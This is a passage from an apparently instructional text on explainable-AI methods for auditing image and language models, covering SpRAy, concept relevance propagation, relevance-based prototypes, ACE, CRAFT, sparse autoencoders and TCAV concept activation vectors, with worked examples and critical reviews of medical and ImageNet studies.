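*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* extends SpRAy so that an analyst can cluster relevance from a hidden layer as well as input heatmaps. It also replaces the manual reading of eigenvalues with a score for each class, so an analyst working with a dataset like ImageNet doesn't have to compare 1,000 lists of eigenvalues.

As in the original, the eigenvectors of the Laplacian give each map a few coordinates, known together as the spectral embedding. The analyst clusters the maps by these coordinates several times, with different numbers of clusters, and measures how well each clustering separates the maps. The measure comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter within clusters to the scatter between them:

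$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ holds the coordinates of map $i$, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all maps. Fisher's method looks for directions $v$ along which the clusters are far apart compared with their own width. In its usual form, it maximises this ratio:

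$$R = \frac{v^\top S^{(b)} v}{v^\top S^{(w)} v}$$

The class's separability score $\tau$ is the average of $R$ over all the clusterings.

Suppose one cluster has the values 1, 2 and 3 on a single coordinate and the other has 7, 8 and 9. The cluster means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5, so the scatter between clusters is 9 + 9 = 18. The scatter within them is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives a ratio of 18/4, or 4.5. If the second cluster had the values 3, 4 and 5 instead, the ratio would be 2/4, or 0.5.

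The formula for $S^{(b)}$ counts every cluster once, whatever its size, so a small group of unusual maps can raise the score considerably. This helps find rare confounders, but only if the clustering step isolates them.

The researchers first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they created a dataset with a fifth of that digit's images in a distinctive colour, and trained a network on it. They then coloured all the validation images to see how much the network relied on colour. Six digits had high separability scores, and for five of them the network's accuracy fell from 98 or 99% on uncoloured images to below 30%. The method failed on the digit 8. Its score was close to zero, although the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 and so had learned to use the colour.

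The researchers scored all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a VGG-16 network, then inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones for likely artifacts. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artifact. In the other two groups, the score predicted artifacts hardly better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained them. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as an artifact, and they describe these judgements as subjective. An auditor can reasonably use the score to decide which classes to inspect first, but not to rule out artifacts in a class.

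The artifacts that they found include:

- **Laptop:** many nearly identical pictures of one laptop lid, rendered from the same angle with different patterns printed on it
- **Garbage truck:** a watermark in the lower left corner
- **Carton:** a watermark of Chinese characters across the centre and another in Latin letters at the lower right, which also appears in other classes
- **Stole:** the heads of shop mannequins, and rounded corners on some of the images
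- **Mountain bike:** a grey border with a watermark
- **Swimming trunks:** bare male upper bodies

The study also covers coloured plasters in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images, and shirt collars in Adience, a collection of face images. Both problems were already known, so these cases are not evidence that SpRAy can discover confounders in those datasets.

The best layer to cluster depends on the artifact. The laptop and mountain bike classes separated most clearly at the input, where their artifacts occupy nearly the same pixels in each image. Swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer. When the researchers divided this class into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to the score, the cluster of upper bodies came third, behind two clusters of valid pictures of swimming trunks. An auditor should therefore try several layers and look beyond the most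 distinct cluster. The researchers suggest that more complex artifacts separate at deeper layers, which makes sense but is hard to establish from three classes.

SpRAy remains in use despite these failures. Delzer and Bender needed to know which images contained a confounder, and in 2026 they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

### Separating a heatmap into concepts

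Hidden-layer relevance produces clusters that are independent of position, but it also leaves the analyst with a list of channel numbers to interpret. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, makes a heatmap for one channel at a time. It uses the LRP rule with one change:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, m_k R_k$$

The factor $m_k$ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for all other neurons in that layer. The analyst picks a class, runs LRP back to the chosen layer, discards the relevance of the other channels, and continues LRP as usual to the pixels.

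Suppose the logit for "dog" is 10, and the channels of one layer have relevance 6 for fur, 3 for eyes and 1 for everything else. If the analyst keeps only the fur channel, the heatmap shows where the fur is, and its values add up to 6 as long as biases absorb no relevance. The heatmaps for fur, eyes and everything else add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. For the northern flicker, this approach separated a "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head from "dots" on the body, and the dots mattered most.

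Names like "red spot" come from looking at example images. The examples for a channel are usually the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the highest relevance, because a strong activation may have little effect on the output.

A picture of a safe with a watermark across its middle illustrates the difference between activation and relevance. Several channels had high relevance at the watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images in which they were most relevant showed that the network uses them to detect written characters. One of these channels, number 361, also had high relevance for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", whose images contain similar watermarks. For "puma" and "spider web", it responded to whiskers and to the web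 itself, which are legitimate evidence. SpRAy examines one class at a time, so an auditor would have to notice the same watermark in several separate analyses to discover that these classes share it.

Achtibat and colleagues also asked people to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. A separate group of 25 participants used each explanation method. With CRP, participants recognised the influence 89.1% of the time when it was present and ruled it out 72.6% of the time when it was absent. With integrated gradients, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing, although these participants were the most confident in their answers. Because participants knew in advance to look for a border, the results show that CRP can help people confirm a suspicion, but not that it helps them discover a problem they didn't expect.

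CRP works best if each channel represents one concept. But a network may spread a concept over several channels or use one channel for several concepts, as with channel 361. The analyst can select a group of channels, but then has to decide which belong together.

### Prototypes of a class

CRP explains one prediction at a time, so it still requires some way of summarising thousands of explanations. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this by clustering the relevance of the channels. They compute a vector $\nu$ for each training image of a class, with one relevance score per channel, and then fit a Gaussian mixture model to these vectors:

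$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

The model represents the vectors as samples from several Gaussian distributions. Gaussian $i$ has a mean $\mu_i$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that determines its shape, and a weight $\lambda_i$, the share of the images it accounts for. Each mean is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts that the network uses to recognise the class. Since a mean is a list of numbers, the researchers illustrate it with the training image whose vector is closest to it.

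The mixture model can also be used to check new predictions. A new image belongs to the cluster under which its vector is most likely, and if the vector is unlikely under every cluster, the prediction is an outlier. Subtracting the cluster's prototype from the vector shows what is unusual about the prediction. For one flamingo image, water contributed more than in the prototype and the colour red contributed less.

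Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance or activations make better prototypes. To measure what they call coverage, they took eight related ImageNet classes, such as different cats, computed one prototype for each, and assigned held-out images to the nearest prototype. Random assignment would be right 12.5% of the time. They also measured stability, which is how similar the prototypes are when computed from different subsets of the data. The table gives the results, in per cent, for relevance from one version of LRP and for the mean activation of each channel.

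| Network | Coverage with relevance | Coverage with activations | Stability with relevance | Stability with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 56.4 | 24.8 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5 | 41.6 | 90.6 | 98.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3 | 36.1 | 96.1 | 92.8 |

Relevance gave much better coverage in all three networks, while activations gave more stable prototypes in two of them. Stable prototypes are of little use if they do not distinguish the groups, so the results favour relevance. But the groups in this test were classes, not strategies within a class. Relevance is computed for a particular class, which may make vectors from different classes easier to tell apart. The advantage could be smaller for an auditor separating two strategies for recognising the same class.

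The prototypes revealed several problems in ImageNet. Some prototypes showed mislabeled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". Others reflected shortcuts, such as dogs with tennis balls or lynxes behind fences. Many pictures of Windsor ties are low-resolution, so the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for a tie. A heatmap could hardly have shown this, because blur covers the whole image.

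The "carton" class shows why both typical and unusual predictions are worth examining. Its main prototype relied most on the Chinese watermark. An auditor who examined only outliers could have missed this, because using the watermark was part of the network's normal behaviour. The outliers included a group of images of cats sitting in cartons, in which the cats' features raised the "carton" score. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, these images got their own prototype.

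Using more prototypes describes the class in more detail and improves coverage, but the prototypes are less stable. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work. They also warn that the covariance matrices are unreliable when there are few images. A full matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, and an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so rare strategies are especially hard to model. K-means is simpler and doesn't estimate covariances, but it gave worse coverage and outlier detection.

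### Discovering concepts from image patches

The methods so far treat the whole image as one item, so a picture of a police van on asphalt counts as a single example of "police van". ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, clusters pieces of images instead. It works as follows:

1. Take 50 images of a class.
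2. Divide each image into about 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size of a normal image, fill the space around it with grey, and run it through the network.
4. Record the activations at one layer and group them with k-means into 25 clusters.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster.
6. Discard clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
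7. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, to measure how the class output responds to the concept.

With these settings, each image yields 145 segments and the class yields 7,250. The fifth step keeps at most 1,000 of them. This removes many odd segments but also makes the clusters look tidier than the data really are.

ACE compares segments by their activations, not their position, so it can group wheels from anywhere in the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3 for 100 ImageNet classes. For "police van", the important concepts included the tyres and the police lettering, while asphalt was unimportant. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of this class and found a jersey in 48.

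ACE's rule for discarding clusters makes it less suitable for finding rare confounders. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. The horse watermark appeared in about a fifth of the photographs, or roughly 10 out of 50. This is less than a quarter, so its cluster would need more than 100 segments, or over ten per watermarked photograph. A small watermark is unlikely to produce that many, so ACE would probably discard it. The rule is a sensible way to remove things like a patch of grass that appears in only one picture, but an auditor looking for confounders should relax it and use more images.

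ACE has other weaknesses. It can return several versions of one concept, such as wavy, calm and shiny water. It can also produce clusters with no obvious common feature, though Ghorbani and colleagues found none among the five most important concepts of any class. It only finds concepts that consist of a connected group of pixels, so it cannot find concepts such as blur or the distance between two objects. The network normally processes whole photographs, so its activations for an isolated segment on a grey background may differ from those for the same object in its usual surroundings.

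*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses different settings, with an earlier layer of the network and 10 clusters by default. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the concept vectors for the last step faster, and the method proved suitable for use with ACE in the paper's tests.

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses a limitation of k-means. In ACE, each segment belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it shows feathers and water together. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image crop as a mixture of concepts. It collects the activations of many crops in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices:

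$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \geq 0, \quad W \geq 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose water has the pattern (4, 0, 2) and feathers have the pattern (0, 3, 1). A crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) contains one unit of each. K-means would have to assign this crop to water or feathers, or create a third cluster for the combination. Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other, so their patterns tend to match recognisable parts.

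CRAFT estimates a concept's importance by varying the amounts in $U$ and measuring how much of the variation in the class output is due to that concept. If a concept seems to mix several things, the analyst can factorise its crops again at an earlier layer. The "recursive" in the method's full name, concept recursive activation factorization, refers to this repetition.

The analyst has to choose the number of concepts, and the factorisation only approximates the activations. Dreyer and colleagues used individual channels for their prototypes partly because channels reproduce the activations exactly. Anything the factorisation leaves out could still influence the model, and it may well leave out a rare confounder, since doing so adds little to the total error.

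### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. A few dozen concepts are rarely enough to describe these vectors, because the text may be about any subject. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are now commonly used to break these vectors into more interpretable parts.

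A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a larger one. In a standard version, it first converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, then reconstructs the vector from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

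The penalty pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each token with only a few. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description shorter but less accurate. Some versions keep a fixed number of the largest features instead of using a penalty. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in activation space, much like a column of $W$ in CRAFT. CRAFT typically finds a few dozen concepts for one class, while a sparse autoencoder may learn tens of thousands of features from general text.

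There are too many features to inspect one by one, so it makes sense to cluster them as well. They can be grouped by how similar their directions are or by how often they are active in the same texts. These groupings can differ. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may point in similar directions but rarely be active on the same token. Features for legal terms and for numbered paragraphs may often be active together even though their directions differ. Both kinds of cluster show how the model's representations are organised. They don't show which features the model uses to produce a particular output, for the same reason that activations don't in an image network. To find that out, a researcher has to compute the features' relevance, or change the features and observe the output.

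A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare several ways of explaining the inside of a network, including clustering and sparse autoencoders. They mention a case in which two research groups studied the same task and reached explanations that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Fit to the data alone may not settle such a disagreement. One of their other criteria, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation $E$ accounts for the observations jointly than one at a time:

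$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E)$$

They conclude that current methods often neglect co-explanation, along with simplicity and the search for general laws. This is a reason to cluster the features of a sparse autoencoder. A long list of features can describe each token well without explaining why certain features occur together, and a cluster gives at least a first description of which ones do.

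Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish how well an explanation fits the data it was made from from how well it predicts new data. One way to test its predictions is to use the explanation for a practical task. Researchers have tried using sparse autoencoder features to remove knowledge from a model, detect properties of a text and build more robust classifiers. Such tests are more informative than a list of features with plausible names, because a feature's name usually comes from the texts that activate it most, and Achtibat and colleagues' objection to choosing examples by activation applies to those names too.

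### Software and a comparison

In 2021, Anders, Neumann and colleagues released three connected tools for analysing relevance over whole datasets. Zennit computes LRP and related explanations for PyTorch models. CoRelAy runs the clustering and the embedding, and ViRelAy displays the results in a browser, where the analyst can select a cluster and see its images and heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues built zennit-crp, which extends Zennit to CRP, and Dreyer and colleagues published their code for prototypes.

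The table compares the methods for finding groups or concepts. It leaves out CRP because CRP explains channels that an analyst has already selected.

| Method | What it groups | What the analyst must choose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Input heatmaps of one class | LRP rules, map size, number of neighbours, number of clusters | Features that move, overlap with others or cover the whole image |
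| Extended SpRAy | Input heatmaps or hidden-layer relevance of one class | The same, plus the layer and the range of cluster numbers | Artifacts in classes with low separability scores |
| Prototypes | Relevance of each channel, for whole images | Layer, LRP rules, number of prototypes | Strategies with few examples, and those that depend on position |
| ACE | Activations of image segments | Segment sizes, layer, number of clusters, rules for discarding clusters | Rare concepts, and those that are not a connected group of pixels |
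| CRAFT | Activations of image crops, as mixtures of concepts | Crop size, layer, number of concepts | Rare concepts that add little to the reconstruction error |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, as mixtures of a few features out of many | Layer, number of features, strength of the penalty, training data | Whatever the reconstruction leaves out, and whether the model uses a feature |

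## Testing a named concept with a concept activation vector

An analyst who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes can test this with a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space that represents stripes. Example images define the concept, so the analyst doesn't have to retrain the network or label stripes in the training data. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a test based on them, TCAV (testing with CAVs).

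### From example images to a score

The test has eight steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of comparison images, usually random ones.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
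5. For each image of the class under study, compute how fast the class's logit changes as the activations move along the CAV.
6. Calculate the share of images for which this rate is positive. This is the TCAV score.
7. Repeat the procedure with many different comparison sets.
8. Compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on random data.

The concept examples can come from any source, and there don't have to be many. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues used an image search engine to collect 30 pictures of each concept. *α-TCAV* (2026), a statistical analysis of the method, treats concept and comparison sets of equal size as the natural choice, because images without the concept are usually easy to obtain.

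The comparison images matter as much as the concept examples, since the linear classifier can use anything that separates the two sets. If all the striped objects are shirts, the CAV may point towards shirts rather than stripes. One remedy is a relative CAV, which compares the concept with related concepts instead of random images. To isolate stripes, for example, Kim and colleagues suggest comparing them with dotted and meshed textures. All the images then show textures, so the classifier has to rely on what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes.

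The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images helps analysts choose a layer. If it barely beats guessing, the concept isn't linearly separable at that layer, and the CAV is probably meaningless. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on a test set one third the size of the training set. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate at later layers. Analysts should check that their software calculates the accuracy correctly. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that version 0.9.0 of Captum, a library that includes TCAV, gave an accuracy of 0.5 even for two perfectly separable sets, although the error did not affect the CAVs.

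In a convolutional network, the analyst also has to decide how to handle spatial positions. Kim and colleagues flatten all of a layer's activations into one vector, so a layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid gives a CAV with 100,352 entries. Rahman and colleagues average each channel over the grid in their own implementation, which for this layer would leave 512 entries but discard information about position.

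The rate in the fifth step is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept:

$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of activations for image $x$, $v$ is the CAV, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the logit of class $k$. The right-hand side means that the analyst needs only the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations, which any deep learning library can compute. If $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, then

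$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the linear classifier gives them weights 3 and 4. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the gradient of the "zebra" logit for five zebra pictures, and the resulting sensitivities.

| Image | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
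|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 | 0.5 |

Moving the activations by 0.1 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.06 for the first image and lower it for the third. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

If we divide every gradient by 100, the sensitivities shrink to 0.006, 0.008, −0.002, 0.004 and 0.005, but the score is still 0.8. The TCAV score measures how consistently the concept pushes the output in one direction, not how strongly. A concept may score 1 with almost no effect on any prediction, or 0.5 with large effects that are positive for half the images and negative for the other half. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. The mean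 sensitivity, for example, would fall from 0.42 to 0.0042 in this case.

A score of 0 means that a small step towards the concept lowers the logit for every image of the class, not that the concept is irrelevant. An irrelevant concept should give scores that vary around 0.5 from one comparison set to the next.

### Is the score better than chance?

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random comparison images each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to see whether the mean score differs from 0.5:

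$$t = \frac{\bar{s} - 0.5}{\sigma / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs. They also halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses.

With 20 runs, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, $t$ is about 8.9, which is highly significant. But with 500 runs and the same standard deviation, a mean of only 0.52 is also significant, with a $t$ of about 3. A concept can therefore pass the test even if its scores lean only slightly one way, so the analyst should look at the mean as well. Using more examples per run does not necessarily help, since *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that this made the CAV more stable but usually left the score about as variable as before.

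It is reasonable to expect an average score of 0.5 over many random directions, but not over repeated runs that reuse one set of random images. Suppose an analyst replaces the concept examples with 30 random photographs, many of which happen to show grass. Every CAV trained on this set would point partly towards grass, whichever comparison images were used. The "zebra" scores could then be consistently above 0.5, and the meaningless concept would pass the test.

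Rahman and colleagues guard against this by comparing each concept with random data instead of a fixed number. They compute 20 scores for the concept, using new concept images and new comparison images each time, and another 20 with a fixed set of random images in place of the concept images. A concept counts as significant only if its scores differ from those of the random set. A single random set is still a weak basis for comparison, and using several would show how much the scores depend on the choice of random images.

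### Stripes, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two networks trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet and Inception-V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. Many results were as expected. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled".

The zebra experiment also shows why the significance test is necessary. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the dotted concept received a high score for "zebra", which would be hard to explain. Its scores were too inconsistent to pass the test, so the researchers discarded them. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes always had the highest score.

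Other results suggested biases. The "apron" class was sensitive to a CAV for women, and "ping-pong ball" to a CAV for a particular race. Earlier researchers had noticed the second association by looking at examples, and TCAV quantified it. The signal for race grew stronger towards the last layers, while stripes influenced the "zebra" output from earlier layers on. These results show that the outputs respond to the directions that Kim and colleagues found, but a direction may not represent gender alone, because the photographs of women might also differ from the comparison images in clothing or setting.

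To see what a CAV represents, an analyst can sort images by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear suits. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. Sorting takes little effort and can reveal associations in a concept set that the analyst didn't intend.

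For "dumbbell", the researchers used only 30 pictures per concept and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agrees with earlier work in which researchers generated an image to maximize the network's score for "dumbbell", and the image included an arm holding the dumbbell. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

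### Captions of known importance

An explanation that matches expectations is weak evidence that the explanation method works, because people tend to find plausible explanations convincing. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could estimate what a network relied on. It had three classes (zebras, cabs and cucumbers), and each image had a one-word caption written at the bottom. In one version, the caption always matched the class. In three others, they replaced some captions with random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced.

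They trained one network on each version, then tested it on images without captions. A network that recognised the objects should still do well, while one that relied on the captions should do badly. The networks' accuracy therefore gave the researchers an approximate answer to compare with TCAV's. For each class, they trained one CAV on its images and another on its captions, with the rest of the pixels shuffled.

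For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks' reliance on the image varied. Their accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept both rose with the noise level. The match is encouraging, but it comes from four networks and from concepts that are much easier to separate than most. A word printed at the bottom of an image has little in common with a cucumber, while a real confounder may be hard to distinguish from legitimate evidence.

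The researchers also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the same networks from saliency maps, which are heatmaps based on gradients. They used the networks with no caption noise and with 100% noise, and made two kinds of map for each, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant saw maps for only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, participants looked at four images with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the image and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

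Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they rated the two concepts about equally or considered the wrong one more important. They reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct answer, the other kind did not. Achtibat and colleagues later obtained a similar result for integrated gradients when they tested whether people could tell that a black border had influenced a prediction.

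The study is good evidence that people can't reliably compare two concepts by looking at saliency maps. It doesn't directly compare the maps with TCAV, because the participants didn't interpret any TCAV scores. They also judged from four images at a time, while a TCAV score summarises a whole class. Part of TCAV's advantage may therefore come from having a single number for many images. A summary of the saliency maps could provide that too, for example by adding up the relevance inside the caption area.

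### A model that grades eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades it from photographs of the eye on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for different signs at different levels, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, so the researchers trained a CAV for each sign.

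At level 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, the results differed from medical practice because a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 scored relatively high, along with the signs of mild disease. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

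This explanation of the errors is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test it by altering the images. The score is also puzzling if taken literally, because it means that, for most level 1 images, a small step towards the aneurysms raises the output for level 1. The error would occur if the step raised the output for level 2 even more, but the score doesn't measure that. An analyst could check this by computing the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits.

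### Concept vectors in language and speech models

For a language model, an analyst can define a concept with texts instead of images, collecting some that contain the concept and some that don't. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes the usual procedure of running both sets through the model and training a linear classifier on the activations of an intermediate layer. The analyst also has to redefine the output, because a language model predicts the next token instead of choosing among a few classes. For example, someone studying gender bias could measure how the logit of "she" changes along a CAV for nursing.

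Many researchers use CAVs to control a language model's output, a technique called steering. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) covers this technique. While the model generates text, researchers add a multiple of the CAV to its activations to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to suppress the concept. For example, if the activation vector is (1, 2) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), adding twice the CAV gives (2.2, 3.6) and raises the component along the CAV from 2.2 to 4.2. Steering is a more direct test than a TCAV score because the researcher can read the resulting text. But a large step may move the activations outside their normal range, so a change in the text does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

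*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* uses the vectors to analyse a model's biases rather than to steer it. Its method, BiasLens, analyses the model's internal concept vectors, so it needs no hand-made test questions. Earlier work on bias relied on sparse autoencoder features that somebody had already interpreted, while BiasLens can start from any concept for which there are suitable texts. According to the paper, a CAV is not interpretable by itself, so analysts need additional tools to relate it to meanings.

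*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applied TCAV to a model that predicts how learners interact with educational videos, using concepts from a theory of multimedia learning. It changed the score to count the examples for which the model was more sensitive to the concept than to a random concept. If the sensitivity is 0.3 to the concept and 0.5 to the random concept, the original score counts the example as positive, but the changed score does not. This removes some of the effects that any direction would have, but makes the result depend on the choice of random concept.

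The same study had 150 combinations of layer and concept to test. At a significance level of 5%, about seven or eight would pass by chance. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value below about 0.0003. Without a correction of this kind, anyone who tests many concepts at many layers will probably find some "strategies" that don't exist.

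*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) adapts the method to models that grade how well people speak a second language. These models output a single proficiency score, so the researchers measure whether the score rises or falls along the CAV. They also multiply the CAV by the average length of the layer's activation vectors, which makes sensitivities comparable between layers and between models. Without this scaling, a step of length 1 would be a 2% change in a layer where the average length is 50, but a 20% change where it is 5. The scaled sensitivity keeps the size of the effect, which the original TCAV score discards.

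### Concept vectors in medical models

Concept vectors suit medicine in one respect, because doctors already have names for the signs they look for. But the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes that researchers have made little use of concept-based explanations in medical imaging, perhaps because users have to supply the example images. Where labelled images exist, finding a CAV is often easy. *FastCAV* tested three ways of computing CAVs for medical concepts on chest X-rays, and all three separated the concepts with high accuracy. High accuracy shows that the network's activations contain information about a concept, but the diagnosis may not depend on it.

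Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a commercial model that detects weak pumping of the heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The model performed well on 681 patients, with an AUC of 0.919. The researchers built CAVs for nine abnormalities that doctors associate with heart failure, using a public collection of labelled ECGs. These are the scores they give for the first of the model's four blocks of layers:

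| Abnormality | TCAV score |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.974 |
| Abnormal T wave | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.816 |

Lee and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the model, conclude that it is consistent with medical knowledge and prioritises these conditions. The scores support the first claim better than the second. The score for left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.978 to 0.990, so the direction of the effect is very consistent. But as the example with two neurons showed, a score close to 1 doesn't mean a large effect. All nine concepts were also known risk factors, so the test had little chance of revealing a problem. Including some abnormalities unrelated to heart failure would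 have been more informative, because if they had scored just as high, the CAVs might simply represent "abnormal ECG".

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) got a less reassuring result with endoscopy images in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. They trained a ResNet-152 network to tell normal images of the digestive tract from abnormal ones, then tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments. For each concept they used 20 pairs of example sets, with 45 images per set. They balanced the sets so that instruments were equally common in the positive and negative examples for polyps, and polyps were equally common in the positive and negative examples for instruments.

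The polyp concept had a score of 1 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal" in every run. The instrument concept was not significant, which seemed reasonable because instruments appear in both kinds of image. But heatmaps from concept relevance propagation suggested that the network treated instruments as evidence for "normal". To test this, the researchers cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones. The pasted instruments might sometimes have covered the abnormal tissue, which would also lower accuracy on abnormal images. Still, the result fits the heatmaps and is a good reason not to treat an insignificant TCAV result as proof that a concept has no influence.

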